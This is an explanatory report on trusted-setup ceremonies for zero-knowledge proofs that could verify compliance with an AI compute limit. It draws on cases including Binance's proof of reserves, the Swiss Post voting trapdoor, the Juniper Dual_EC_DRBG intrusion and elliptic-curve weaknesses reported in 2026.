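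Cryptographers soon applied the new methods to discrete logarithms, according to 菅野, chief technology officer of the Japanese company GMO Connect. Within about a week, Akshima and colleagues and, separately, Kaarelson had described randomized subexponential algorithms for elliptic curves. On 24 November, Liu, Zhang and Ren added one that needs no randomness.

With the older methods, the work doubles whenever the group's size grows by two bits. A subexponential algorithm's work eventually grows more slowly, but it may start so high that the algorithm is faster only at sizes nobody uses.

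菅野 worked through the November algorithm for P-256, a 256-bit curve that many websites use for their certificates. One stage, which tries combinations by brute force, would by itself take far more work than the older attacks. 菅野 therefore saw no reason to lower the usual security estimate of 128 bits for P-256, but did not rule out a faster way to do that stage. For now, these algorithms wouldn't help an operator recover a trapdoor.

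### The undisclosed weakness

A more serious discovery remains secret. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

In a joint statement with OpenAI three days later, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, and that both companies would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

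Some readers confused this with Anthropic's published work on lattices, the mathematics behind the new standards. According to *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026), that work includes a quantum attack that would need more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The US standards institute, NIST (2026), assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its standards.

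The NSA's advisory of 2 December asked organisations that run national security systems to record which algorithms they use and to look especially for unapproved ones. Its examples of unapproved algorithms included "pairing-based cryptography" and all elliptic curves except P-384 and P-521 for the usual key exchanges and signatures. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, inferred that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than thought, and noted that most pairing systems use groups of about that size.

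Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already required P-384 or long RSA keys (RSA is an older method that doesn't use elliptic curves), so Hurst would have expected much the same list even without a new attack. The mention of pairings is therefore weak evidence of a new attack on them.

Browser makers' actions are stronger evidence, at least for P-256. The Chrome team plans to stop trusting P-256 keys held by certificate authorities on 15 March 2027. Garrett (2026) noted in *What do we do with keys?* that Chrome would keep trusting 2,048-bit RSA keys in the same role, although P-256 is usually rated much stronger. Garrett inferred that P-256 is now probably the weaker of the two. The security writer Bruce Schneier reported hearing from a reliable source that P-256 was "broken", which cryptographers say of any scheme that can be attacked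 with less work than expected.

The most specific claim is a rumour, reported in *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026), that an N-bit curve now provides N/3 bits of security instead of N/2. A 256-bit curve would then have about 85 bits. Cook put the energy cost of an attack at around $100 million, with estimates ranging from $10 million to $1 billion.

At 10 billion steps per second per chip, a generous rate for curve arithmetic, the operator's 10,000 chips would need about 12,000 years for 2⁸⁵ steps. The electricity would cost tens of billions of dollars, so Cook's estimate implies purpose-built hardware that is hundreds of times more efficient. A state could build such hardware, and if it wanted to hide several large training runs, $100 million would be a modest price for a trapdoor it could use every quarter.

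A compute limit would regulate the companies that found these weaknesses. They reported their findings promptly, but only to the US government. In a treaty between rivals, one side could therefore know how to recover a trapdoor while the other didn't know which curves were affected. Drake estimated that public models trail unreleased ones by about nine months, so the other side might find out before long.

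### What is known about pairing curves

Justin Drake and Antonio Sanso wrote the Ethereum Foundation's 6 December warning that the BN254 curve is insecure, according to *이더리움재단 “BN254 안전하지 않다”…L1은 무사한데 토네이도 캐시 이용자엔 인출 권고* (채, 2026). *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reported that the Foundation considered the curve vulnerable to today's computers but said the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets were safe. The Foundation advised people with money in Tornado Cash, which relies on Groth16 proofs over BN254, to withdraw it.

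Users withdrew more than 5,000 ETH, but researchers disputed both the evidence for the warning and whether an attack would be practical, according to *Ethereum Foundation Warns Tornado Cash Users Over BN254 Risk* (Brooks, 2026). Nobody has published an attack that would justify the warning or shown a trapdoor recovered from a real setup. BN254 was already the weaker curve, with about 100 bits of security, so a moderate improvement in attacks would do more damage to it than to BLS12-381.

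Much less is public about BLS12-381. Ethereum uses it for KZG and for the signatures of its validators, the computers that approve new blocks. According to Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin said that the validators' cryptography was no longer comfortably safe.

The rumour about P-256 doesn't establish how secure BLS12-381 would be, because N in the N/3 rule could mean either the curve's 255-bit group size or its 381-bit coordinate size. The first gives 85 bits of security and the second gives 127. It is also unclear whether an attack on P-256 would carry over to pairing curves, which have a different structure.

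A regulator should still act on the BN254 warning. Changing proof systems because of a mistaken warning would do less harm than leaving an operator who secretly knew τ able to forge every report. The largest ready-made setups, Ignition and Perpetual Powers of Tau, both use BN254, so neither is now a good choice for a new compliance system.

Moving to a larger pairing curve would require a new ceremony. Bulletproofs don't need pairings, so an operator could move them to P-384 and derive new generators from a public string without a ceremony. If the N/3 rumour were true, P-384 would provide 128 bits of security.

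### Ethereum's plan to replace KZG

Ethereum's developers have proposed replacing KZG. EconoTimes reported on 2 December that an upgrade called PQAI would use hash-based methods to check that data is available, the task Ethereum's KZG setup was made for. The upgrade would also replace the network's elliptic-curve signatures with ones based on the Keccak hash function, and use leanVM for proofs. Drake said that each part would be formally verified end to end.

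If the upgrade goes ahead, nobody will need the setup with 141,416 contributions for its original purpose. Compliance proofs could still use its SRS, but Ethereum's developers would have less reason to watch for attacks on it.

### What survives a break

Old proofs would still hide the counters. Honestly generated Groth16 proofs and Pedersen commitments reveal nothing about them, even to someone with the trapdoor and unlimited computing power. Secrecy that doesn't depend on the attacker's computing power is called statistical. PLONK gets it from the random multiples added to its polynomials, so the operator's experts should check that the software adds enough of them.

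Encrypted messages do not have this protection. If the chips sent their counters to a central server using elliptic-curve encryption, a verifier that had recorded the traffic could decrypt it if the curve were later broken. An operator should therefore use post-quantum encryption for this traffic now.

Pedersen commitments would no longer be binding, so an operator that recovered h could make valid new proofs about false counters. Hash commitments would stay binding, so even if the proof system uses curve points, the chips should sign a hash of each counter combined with a random number that hides it.

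The signatures could fail too, whichever proof system the operator uses. Someone who can compute discrete logarithms can recover a chip's private key from its public key and sign false counts. With existing methods, breaking 10,000 keys together takes about 100 times as much computation as breaking one, so the setup is an easier target. But keys in hardware are hard to replace. Garrett notes that most security chips more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA, and that physically extracting a key from one probably costs tens of thousands of dollars at most. For an operator with physical access to its own chips, extracting keys may be cheaper than attacking the curve.

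New forgeries are the main threat to old reports. A proof made in 2027 doesn't reliably show when it was made, so if the curve were broken in 2031, anyone could then make an equally valid proof for the same quarter. A court could then rely on the 2027 proof only if it had evidence that the proof existed before anyone could have forged it.

The operator and the verifier can create that evidence by hashing each report when it arrives and either depositing the hash with several independent archives or printing it in a newspaper. An archive's elliptic-curve signature wouldn't be enough, since an attacker could forge that too.

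A timestamp also helps only if it is earlier than the first secret use of the attack. Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, speculates that the NSA has known of a weakness in 256-bit curves for more than a decade. There is no direct evidence for this, but the possibility might lead a rival state to reject even old, reliably dated proofs. The operator could then prove the old totals again with a STARK, provided the chips had signed hash commitments with keys that were still secure at the time.

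## When an interested party chose the parameters

Anyone who generates a setup alone can keep the trapdoor, so they don't need to break the elliptic curve to recover it. Several systems outside AI have used parameters chosen by a company or an authority with a stake in the result. Of these, the closest analogy to proving compliance with a compute limit is the proof of reserves that crypto exchanges publish.

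### Binance's proof of reserves

A cryptocurrency exchange holds coins for its customers and could secretly spend or lend them. After FTX collapsed in November 2022, its competitors began publishing evidence that they still had their customers' coins. An exchange proves the total it owes customers, and anyone can compare this with the coins at its public blockchain addresses. An exchange that is short of coins has a reason to understate what it owes, just as an operator that has exceeded its compute limit has a reason to understate the compute it used.

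Binance, the largest exchange, started with a hash tree of customer balances. In 2023 it explained that an exchange could lower the total in such a tree by adding a fake account with a negative balance. To prevent this, Binance added Groth16 proofs that the total includes every balance and that no customer's net balance is below zero. It split its customers into batches of 864 and estimated that 1,000 servers could make all the proofs in two hours for about $1,000.

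In Binance's published code, *zkmerkle-proof-of-solvency* (2023), one person makes the keys by running a program called keygen with a single command. In an early version, this took about six hours on one machine. The code still used keygen after an update in March 2025, but for two circuits instead of one. The instructions in both versions include no other participants and no transcript.

Binance acknowledged this weakness in a 2023 post, which said that security "relies heavily on the setup" of the keys and that a multi-party setup was very close. BNB Chain, a blockchain project that Binance started, had already published a ceremony tool for Groth16, described in its *Guide to MPC Contribution Ceremony*. BNB Chain based the tool on the 2017 protocol but left out the random beacon, citing Kohlweiss and colleagues. It archived the tool in June 2024, and Binance doesn't appear to have held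 a ceremony for its reserves keys.

Binance also worked with the company Polyhedra on a replacement that would use setups others had already completed. *Proof of Reserves from Polynomial Commitment* calls running a new setup for the existing system "challenging in practice". There is no sign that the replacement has gone into use.

Customers can check that the tree contains their own balance, which requires only hashes, and can run the verification program on every proof. But they can't tell whether Binance kept the trapdoor. Suppose three customers have 50, 30 and 20 coins. With the trapdoor, Binance could forge a proof that it owes 70 coins instead of 100, and all three customers would still find their balances recorded correctly. There is no evidence that Binance has done this.

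The first version of the circuit offered an easier way to cheat. Four days after the launch, *Binance zk-SNARKs Proof of Solvency* (Ciattaglia, Barwikowski and colleagues, 2023), a review by the security firm Hacken, reported that the circuit didn't limit the size of a coin's price. To carry figures from one batch to the next, the circuit packed each coin's total balance, total debt and price into one large number, and without that limit, different figures could produce the same number. In decimal, for example, a debt of 2 and a price of 3 would pack into 23, but so would a debt of 1 and a price of 13, because 10 + 13 = 23.

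Binance could have used this flaw to raise a coin's price within a batch of fake customers, making a single coin appear to cover enormous loans. Those loans would have reduced the amount Binance appeared to owe. Binance fixed the circuit promptly, but the reviewers warned that nobody could rely on proofs made before the fix.

Their list of problems left out the setup but included a risk they rated as low, that Binance could leave out customers it expected not to check. Binance can tell who checks, because customers have to download a file from its website first. A compute operator could similarly leave out chips it expected no inspector to look for.

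The proof mattered most after hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance in October 2026. Binance took a new snapshot of its reserves on 31 October and said customers could verify the backing of ten major coins once it had generated the proof, which would take 40 to 50 hours (Binance, 2026). It announced on 2 November that the proof was complete, according to NewsBTC's *Binance Publishes New Proof-of-Reserves Snapshot Following October Attack* (2026). Unless Binance had changed its setup without publicising it, customers were relying on its word that nobody had kept the trapdoor, when it had an unusually strong reason to look solvent.

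### OKX's move to STARKs

OKX, a rival exchange, adopted a STARK for its reserves in April 2023, two months after Binance introduced Groth16. OKX (2023) said the change would let users verify its solvency independently. OKX's *Proof of Reserves* describes the algorithm as transparent. These are general reasons, and OKX doesn't appear to have criticised Binance's setup or named the trapdoor as its motive. But a transparent system allows a kind of independent verification that Binance's keys don't.

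The first version produced about 1.2 gigabytes of proofs. According to OKX's *Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, the second version reduced this to about 500 kilobytes by proving that earlier proofs were valid and repeating the process until one proof remained. The second version uses Plonky2, a software framework that combines PLONK's way of describing circuits with FRI.

Another exchange, Backpack, has since reused the design. *PoRv2* (2025), by the security firm OtterSec, describes the system the two companies built. They started from OKX's algorithm because it was the fastest they knew of, and changed the circuits to make them easier to verify. Backpack's customers don't have to trust OKX, because there is no secret that OKX could have kept, but they still have to check the number of queries, since Plonky2 is older than the disproof of the STARK conjecture.

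### Swiss Post's voting system

In the Swiss Post case, researchers found the code that created the trapdoor and used it to make false proofs. Swiss Post, the national postal service, offered an internet voting system developed by the Spanish company Scytl. Several servers, called mixers, shuffled the encrypted votes in turn so that nobody could link a vote to a voter. Each mixer also had to prove that it hadn't changed any votes.

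These proofs used Pedersen commitments, which are binding only if the prover doesn't know how the generators are related. In *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) found that each mixer chose its own generators. The software computed the generators from random numbers, so the mixer briefly held the trapdoor in memory. An honest mixer would discard it, but an auditor couldn't check that it had. Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni found the same flaw independently.

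In a shuffle proof, a random challenge gives each vote a weight, and the verifier checks that every candidate's total weight is the same before and after the shuffle. The encryption allows this comparison without revealing the votes. In a demonstration by Lewis and colleagues, the votes were for candidates 2, 2, 3 and 7. The mixer changed the second vote from 2 to 3, so candidate 3 won instead of candidate 2.

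Suppose the challenge is 2 and the weights are its powers, 2, 4, 8 and 16. To keep the example simple, the mixer leaves the votes in their original order.

| Candidate | Weight before | Weight after, using 2, 4, 8, 16 | Weight after, using 6, 0, 8, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
| 7 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The proof fails with the correct weights because the totals don't match, but with the false weights in the last column, the altered vote doesn't affect the totals, so they match. The mixer commits to its weights once, and two checks use that commitment. One confirms that the weights are the correct numbers in some order, and the other compares the totals. A mixer with the trapdoor can use the correct weights in the first check and the false ones in the second, so both pass.

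For this attack, the mixer also needs the random numbers that voters' devices used to encrypt the votes. It could get them by infecting the devices, which the system was supposed to withstand. In a second attack, the last mixer doesn't need those numbers because it can decrypt the votes. It could add votes for one candidate if that candidate's code number was also the base number of the encryption, which the rules allowed. Otherwise, it could still choose ballots to spoil based on their votes.

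Scytl's formal security proof assumed that the shuffle was sound and didn't cover the choice of generators. Lewis and colleagues saw no evidence that anyone had planted the flaw, and thought that well-meaning programmers who didn't fully understand the protocol could easily have made the mistake. They warned that no change to the audit could reveal whether a mixer had used the trapdoor. The only remedy was to generate the parameters in a way that outsiders could check, and to make that check part of every verification.

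Swiss Post and Scytl said they had switched to a published US standard for generating the parameters. Lewis and colleagues considered this appropriate but hadn't seen the new code. The researchers soon found other faults, including one in the proof that the final decryption was correct. Haines, Lewis and colleagues explained in *How not to prove your election outcome* that, together, the faults undermined both voters' ability to check their own votes and the public's ability to check the count. The system went out of use.

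Swiss Post bought the rights from Scytl in spring 2020 and revised the protocol and code, according to *A privacy attack on the SwissPost e-voting system* by Cortier, Debant and Gaudry. They found a different flaw in the revised system that would have let dishonest authorities learn how targeted people had voted.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and the Juniper intrusion

The NSA designed the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, and NIST published it as a standard in 2006. Encryption software creates its keys from random numbers, so anyone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. The standard specified two curve points, P and Q, without evidence of how the NSA had chosen Q.

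The generator keeps a secret number s. It computes sQ, from which it takes its output, and sP, from which it takes the next secret number. Someone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can multiply sQ by d to get sP, which reveals the next secret number and lets them predict all later output. For example, if d is 10 and s is 7, multiplying 7Q by 10 gives 70Q, which equals 7P.

The real generator outputs only 30 of the 32 bytes needed to identify the point, so the attacker has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which takes a computer very little time. Without d, predicting the output would require solving a discrete logarithm.

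Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft cryptographers, pointed out this possibility in 2007. The standard remained in force until September 2013, when The New York Times reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. The documents strongly suggested that the NSA had designed the generator to be breakable, and NIST withdrew its recommendation.

By then, Juniper Networks had been using Dual_EC_DRBG for five years in routers that protect private network connections. *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018) reconstructs the history from dozens of versions of the software. In October 2008, Juniper had added the generator with its own Q instead of the NSA's. Juniper later cited its own Q as a safeguard but never explained how it had generated it, so customers could not know whether anyone, at Juniper or elsewhere, had the matching d.

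In 2012, an intruder got into Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a different point. The intruder also changed the expected answer in the software's self-test, so the test still passed. Official releases contained the new Q for more than three years. During that time, Juniper publicly assured customers that it used points it had generated itself, which was no longer true.

Juniper had also claimed that a second generator processed the output before anyone could see it. Because of a programming mistake, the second generator never ran, and the laboratory that certified the product missed this. The router sends a random value openly at the start of a connection, and the 2008 release had increased its length from 20 bytes to 32. An attacker needs at least 26 bytes of output to predict the rest, so the longer value exposed enough.

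To confirm that the attack worked, Checkoway and colleagues bought a router and installed a Q whose d they knew. They decrypted connections using only each connection's own traffic. The router's output looks equally random with either Q, so inspecting it would not have revealed the intrusion. Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found the unauthorised code in an internal review. Its first fix restored the original Q, and it agreed to remove Dual_EC_DRBG only after press coverage of the researchers' findings.

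The intruder had to change very little because the software already contained a place for a trapdoor. Compliance verification software that stores a Groth16 verification key also contains one. An operator that broke into the regulator's systems could replace the key with one whose trapdoor it knew. If several operators used the same key, the honest ones would notice because their proofs would start to fail. A regulator that checked only one operator would get no such warning. It could protect itself by comparing the key with copies held elsewhere before each verification, instead of relying on a self-test that an intruder could also change.

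### Digital identity wallets

Developers of digital identity wallets must decide about a setup before most of their systems are in use. A wallet stores credentials such as a driving licence on a phone, and a zero-knowledge proof lets the owner show a website that they are over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth. Anyone who held the setup's trapdoor could produce the same proof without a licence.

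Google's Longfellow avoids a trusted setup. Frigo and shelat explain in *Anonymous Credentials from ECDSA* (2024) that many organisations issue credentials, including every US state, and that websites need one system that works with all of them. They considered a ceremony involving all the issuers "highly impractical and unlikely". In a talk the next year, *ZK Credentials from ECDSA* (2025), they said that coordinating people takes substantial resources. They objected mainly because a setup would be hard to organise, rather than because they suspected someone would cheat.

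Frigo and shelat also wanted to use the security hardware that issuers and phones already have. It supports only older signature methods, and they estimated that changing the relevant parts of a phone takes about five years. They wanted to avoid pairings because issuers would have to accept new cryptographic assumptions. Apart from the signatures already on the credentials, Longfellow's security relies only on a hash function such as SHA-256.

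Longfellow keeps its computation small with sumcheck, a method that replaces a long sum with a check at one random point. Suppose the prover claims that 3 + 2a + 5ab adds up to 21 over the four cases in which a and b are each 0 or 1. The prover first adds the two cases for b and sends the result, 6 + 9a. The verifier confirms that this adds up to 6 + 15 = 21 over both values of a, then picks a random a, say 4. The prover now has to show that 11 + 20b adds up to 6 + 9 × 4 = 42 over both values of b, and 11 + 31 = 42. A random b, say 2, leaves a single value to check. Longfellow hides these messages and proves that the verifier would have accepted them. Frigo and shelat found that this requires 25 to 100 times less committed data than proving the circuit directly.

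Microsoft's Crescent uses Groth16 because its proofs are small, quick to verify and don't require an exchange of messages, according to the company's *Crescent library brings privacy to digital identity systems*. Issuers with compatible credential formats can also share one set of parameters. In Microsoft's sample application, a "Crescent service" generates the parameters in advance, so websites have to trust whoever runs the service.

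In an outside comparison, eid-privacy (2025) noted that the many wallet owners and websites would struggle to generate the parameters together, and that the alternative was to trust a third party to generate them. It found no documented use or outside audit of Crescent. Longfellow had an outside audit, and its developers had fixed the serious problems the auditors found.

| | Longfellow | Crescent |
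|---|---|---|
| Setup | None | Needed for each credential format |
| Parameters from the setup | None | About 500 megabytes to 1.1 gigabytes |
| Preparation for each credential | None | 20 to 140 seconds on a workstation |
| Time to make each proof | About 1.2 seconds on a phone | About 1 second |
| Data sent to the website | About 300 kilobytes | About 1 to 15 kilobytes |

Crescent's main advantage is that it sends little data. It can reuse the slow part of its work because a Groth16 proof can be re-randomised for each website. A forger can use the same technique to disguise a false proof.

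Microsoft researchers have since developed an alternative without a trusted setup. Kaviani and Setty (2026) report in *Vega* that proving a statement about a credential of about 2 kilobytes takes 92 milliseconds and produces a 108-kilobyte proof. In announcing Vega, Microsoft said that one drawback of earlier systems was having to repeat a setup whenever the logic changed.

### How compute compliance differs

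Binance and Juniper could both be honest about the parameters they generated, but neither can prove it. The same would be true of an operator that made its own Groth16 keys, so an honest operator has its own reason to want others involved in the setup.

| Case | Who chose the parameters | Difference from compute compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Binance | The exchange being checked | Millions of customers can each check their own balance, and an exchange without enough coins eventually can't pay them |
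| Swiss Post | Each mixer whose work was being checked | Public generators could remove the trapdoor without a ceremony, which is possible for Bulletproofs but not Groth16 |
| Dual_EC_DRBG and Juniper | The NSA, then Juniper, then an intruder | The trapdoor exposed secrets instead of allowing false statements to pass |
| Crescent's sample application | The service supplying the parameters | A ceremony would have to satisfy a very large number of issuers and websites |

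A trapdoor is more dangerous for compute than in Binance's case. An operator usually owns all the chips in its fleet, so no customers have a reason to look for missing counters. Nothing like a failed withdrawal would expose a false report either, so a company that trained a model over the limit could keep reporting compliance indefinitely.

Frigo and shelat's objection to a ceremony is much weaker for a compute treaty than for identity wallets. A treaty might have only two parties and a few dozen data centres, so the parties could realistically all take part. With only four reports a year, they also have less need for Crescent's small proofs.

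## Who should take part in the ceremony

The smallest useful ceremony has two participants, an operator and the regulator that checks its reports. Neither has to trust the other. The regulator protects itself by contributing to both phases and destroying its secret numbers, and the operator protects its counters by checking the finished parameters.

Kohlweiss and colleagues proved that secrecy holds for any parameters that pass the transcript check, even if every contributor was dishonest. The operator still has a reason to contribute, because if it adds a number of its own and then destroys that number, it knows that the regulator can't forge proofs.

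### A ceremony for two

Campanelli and colleagues suggested a joint setup for the buyer and seller of a Sudoku solution, who could then reuse the parameters for later sales. The slides for *WI Is Not Enough* estimate that the joint setup would take more than three hours, compared with one minute for the original program. That is too slow for a puzzle sale but not for a compliance system. At the speeds given earlier, two participants using the newer Groth16 protocol would need about an hour of computation for a circuit with two million equations.

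The ceremony could run as follows:

1. Both sides agree on the circuit, the list of points to generate and the deadlines, and sign a hash of these documents.
2. The operator and then the regulator take a turn in Phase 1. Each side computes the starting parameters for Phase 2 and compares them with the other's.
3. The operator draws its Phase 2 number, say 12, publishes the new parameters with its proof, and destroys the number.
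4. The regulator checks this turn, draws 9 and updates the parameters. δ is now 12 × 9 = 108, or 7 modulo 101. The regulator destroys the 9.
5. The operator checks the whole transcript, including its own contributions, and both sides sign a hash of the verification key.

An operator that secretly kept the 12 still needs the 9 to find δ, and a regulator that kept the 9 needs the 12.

The regulator goes last so that no later participant can discard its contribution. Bottinelli (2020), in *Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation*, describes a two-person ceremony in which the second participant throws away the first one's contribution. The regulator could detect this from the transcript, but it doesn't have to rely on that check if it produces the final file itself.

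The operator's check has to cover every point. Campanelli and colleagues proposed a quicker check of only a few points, but Fuchsbauer showed that it wasn't enough. A malicious regulator could pass it after altering a single point so that proofs are valid only if one chosen private value is zero. In a compliance circuit, the regulator could choose one bit of one chip's counter. If the bit were 1, the operator's proof would fail, and the regulator could infer the bit from the missing report. A full transcript check rules this out. The Electric Coin Company pointed out after the Sudoku attack that Zcash's transcript guaranteed that its parameters had the correct form.

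### When one side stops or suspects a leak

Either participant can block a two-party ceremony by not taking its turn. *SoK*, a survey of about 40 ceremonies by Wang, Cohney and Bonneau, notes that when participants take turns, everyone can see who stopped. The organisers can set a time limit and continue without anyone who misses it.

In a two-party ceremony, if the operator misses its deadline, the regulator can finish alone and still rely on the proofs. The operator can still protect its secrets by checking the parameters, but it can no longer be sure that the regulator can't forge proofs. If the regulator drops out, the operator can't finish alone, because nobody else could trust its proofs. The law should provide for this by excusing late reports or by naming a substitute in advance, such as an independent research institute.

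Failed checks are harder to handle. Cankaya warns that a technical mismatch doesn't show whether somebody cheated or a machine malfunctioned, and that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every fault as a violation. The two sides should therefore agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive steps. In a ceremony, the first step could be to send the file again, the second to check it with different software, and the third to repeat the turn with a new secret number. An investigation would follow only if one side kept failing.

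The regulator may discover long after the ceremony that an intruder copied the 9 from its computer. If the operator kept the 12 and has obtained the 9, it knows δ. The regulator can't find out whether the operator did either, so it has to assume that the operator could have forged every report since the theft.

One more Phase 2 turn protects future reports. If the regulator draws 5 in that turn, δ becomes 35, and the stolen number is no longer enough to forge a proof. If the intruder also took the regulator's Phase 1 numbers, the two sides have to add new contributions to Phase 1 and then repeat Phase 2 from the beginning. In both cases, the operator should prove the doubtful totals again from its saved counters.

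A regulator might hesitate to admit that it lost a secret, and an operator that obtained the secret would keep quiet, so a treaty could let either side demand a new Phase 2 turn at any time without giving a reason. Each turn takes only minutes, so unnecessary demands would waste little time.

### Others who rely on the proof

If only the operator and the regulator take part in the ceremony, they can pool their secret numbers and learn the trapdoor. A court, another state or a member of the public could not detect this from the transcript, which would look the same as an honest one.

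Buterin's *How do trusted setups work?* (2022) explains that everyone who used Zcash was trusting at least one of the six participants in its 2016 setup ceremony to be honest. One of them, the Bitcoin developer Peter Todd, burned his computer's components with a propane torch on camera, according to CoinDesk's *Zcash and the Art of Security Theater* (2016). Todd nevertheless said that it was impossible to prove to a third party that the six hadn't colluded, and he later gave a talk about the ceremony titled *Cryptographic hocus-pocus meaning nothing*. Burning the hardware could not show that nobody had copied his secret number first.

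Anyone who relies on the proof has to contribute to the ceremony or trust someone who does. The table starts with the operator alone and adds one participant in each row.

| Participant added | Possible motive to collude with the operator | Who must now collude to forge a proof |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Wants to hide compute above the limit | The operator alone |
| Domestic regulator | Wants to protect a national company from foreign limits | Operator and regulator |
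| Chip maker | Sells more chips if the limit fails, and depends on its government for export licences | The two above and the chip maker |
| Independent institute | May depend on one side for money, or employ someone under pressure | The three above and the institute, or a thief who took its number |
| Rival state | Usually none, but two states could secretly agree to exceed the limit together | All of the above and the rival state |
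| Open public | Unknown | Possibly nobody new, if the earlier participants made the public contributions under other names |

The rival state adds the most credibility to the ceremony, because it would lose by helping the operator. Even if it isn't generally trustworthy, a court can believe that the state destroyed its secret number, because a surviving copy could help its opponent.

If a treaty has more members, each of them can still take a turn. At the speeds given earlier, 30 states would need about 14 hours of computation for both phases, and each state would then need to trust only itself. A court could appoint an institute to contribute on its behalf, but only before the ceremony, and therefore before the dispute.

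### An operator backed by its own government

In Cankaya's worst case, a government that wants one of its companies to train a model above the treaty limit colludes with all its domestic companies, so including those companies in the ceremony offers no protection. Chip makers offer none either, since Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust them to resist their own governments.

The ceremony might have 40 participants, 39 of them from the operator's country: the company, its regulator, several chip makers and many universities. The foreign verifier has to treat those 39 as one participant, because their government may be able to obtain all their numbers. If their numbers multiply to 12 and the foreign verifier's is 9, the verifier is in the same position as the regulator in the two-party ceremony. Its own contribution is enough to stop the forgery, even if the other 39 work together.

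The operator's government would therefore try to steal the 9 or keep the foreign verifier out of the ceremony. To make theft harder, the verifier should take its turn at home, using a computer and software from its own suppliers. It can also take three turns, with separate teams in separate buildings, so that a thief would need all three numbers. Repeated turns protect a party from its own mistakes and from disloyal staff, but they give no assurance to anyone who distrusts that party.

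If the operator's government excludes foreign participants on security grounds, the foreign verifier should reject any proof made with the resulting parameters. The operator has no good technical reason to keep foreigners out, because a dishonest contributor can't weaken the operator's secrecy if the operator checks the parameters.

### Why the number of participants can mislead

Bottinelli makes the usual argument for large ceremonies, that each additional contributor makes it more likely that at least one is honest. This is true if the contributors act independently. If each of six contributors has an independent 10 percent chance of being dishonest or careless, the chance that all six fail is one in a million.

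But suppose there is also a 5 percent chance that the organiser controls every contribution. The total risk is then about 6 percent with two contributors and about 5 percent with either six or 5,000. Someone who is 99 percent sure that one contributor they recognise took part honestly faces a risk of at most 1 percent, even if all the others are fake.

High turnout may also just mean that taking part was easy. According to Wang and colleagues, Tornado Cash attracted 1,114 contributions, each taking 3 seconds and involving 11 megabytes of data. DeGate, a cryptocurrency exchange, had only five in its Phase 2, but each took 14 hours and involved 370 gigabytes. Bottinelli credits Tornado Cash's record turnout partly to software that let people contribute from a web browser.

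L2BEAT's *The trusted setups framework for ZK Catalog* proposes grading ceremonies partly by size. The middle grade requires at least 30 contributions and the top grade 150, though L2BEAT admits these figures are somewhat arbitrary. The framework also requires public identifiers, because without them the organisers could have made every contribution themselves. However, it accepts email and Ethereum addresses, and one person can create as many of these as they like. A ceremony between two hostile states would get the lowest grade because it had only two contributions, even though each state would have good reason to rely on it.

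A participant's identity makes the ceremony more credible to a relying party only if that party knows who took part. Edward Snowden was one of Zcash's six participants in 2016, but this became public only in 2022 (Fortune, 2022). Until then, people who would have trusted him to destroy his secret number had no extra reason to trust the ceremony. A participant who needs to stay anonymous can publish a hash of their name, their contribution and a random number during the ceremony. If they later reveal the name and the random number, others can check that they didn't invent the claim afterwards.

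Todd had also used a false name and had been sceptical of the ceremony beforehand. Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony* explains that the company had secretly hired the security firm NCC Group to run another of the six computers and look for signs of attack. For someone who suspected the company, Todd's participation is better evidence than NCC Group's, because NCC Group was working for the company. For the same reason, a foreign verifier should choose and pay its own auditors.

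### How to run it

Each participant should use a computer that has never been connected to a network. In the 2016 ceremony, a second, networked computer at each site burned incoming data onto discs for the isolated one. Relaying data among the six sites took two days, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Crazy Security Behind the Birth of Zcash, the Inside Story*. The newer protocol uses the isolated computer only once in each phase. Wang and colleagues also recommend buying the computer from a randomly chosen shop, so that an attacker can't tamper with it in advance.

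The secret number can be hard to delete. Bottinelli warns that a finished function can leave its variables in memory, and that a compiler may remove the command to erase them because the program never uses that memory again. The participant should therefore use code designed to prevent this, then destroy the computer. People have chosen the number using randomness from lava lamps, a satellite and biscuits scattered on a floor. A participant can hash several such sources together with the computer's own random numbers, so that one good source is enough.

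The software should be reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the published source code gets exactly the same program. A participant can then confirm that the program it received matches the code its experts reviewed. Two rival states would do better still to write separate programs from a shared specification, so that one bug couldn't expose both secrets. Ethereum's KZG ceremony had ten implementations. Wang and colleagues found that many other projects documented their procedures so poorly that participants had to use the organisers' code.

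If the parties want a random beacon, they should choose its source before the first turn and use a value that appears only after the last. Zcash's Sapling ceremony chose a future Bitcoin block in advance and hashed its identifier 2⁴² (about 4.4 trillion) times. If every participant is malicious, they can collude to compromise the parameters even with a sound beacon, because the beacon's factor is public and they can include it in their calculation. Wang and colleagues therefore go too far in saying that the parameters remain secure in that case.

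Each side should keep a complete copy of the transcript. Wang and colleagues mark the transcripts as not fully available to the public for 15 of the 39 entries in their table. Sometimes the files still exist but are hard to find. For example, L2BEAT gave the Celo Plumo ceremony its lowest grade because it couldn't find the transcript, and a reader later posted a link to it.

The transcript shows whether participants followed the specification, but the Zcash flaw was in the specification itself. Before the first participant takes a turn, experts from each side should separately work out which points the security proof allows and compare their lists with the specification.

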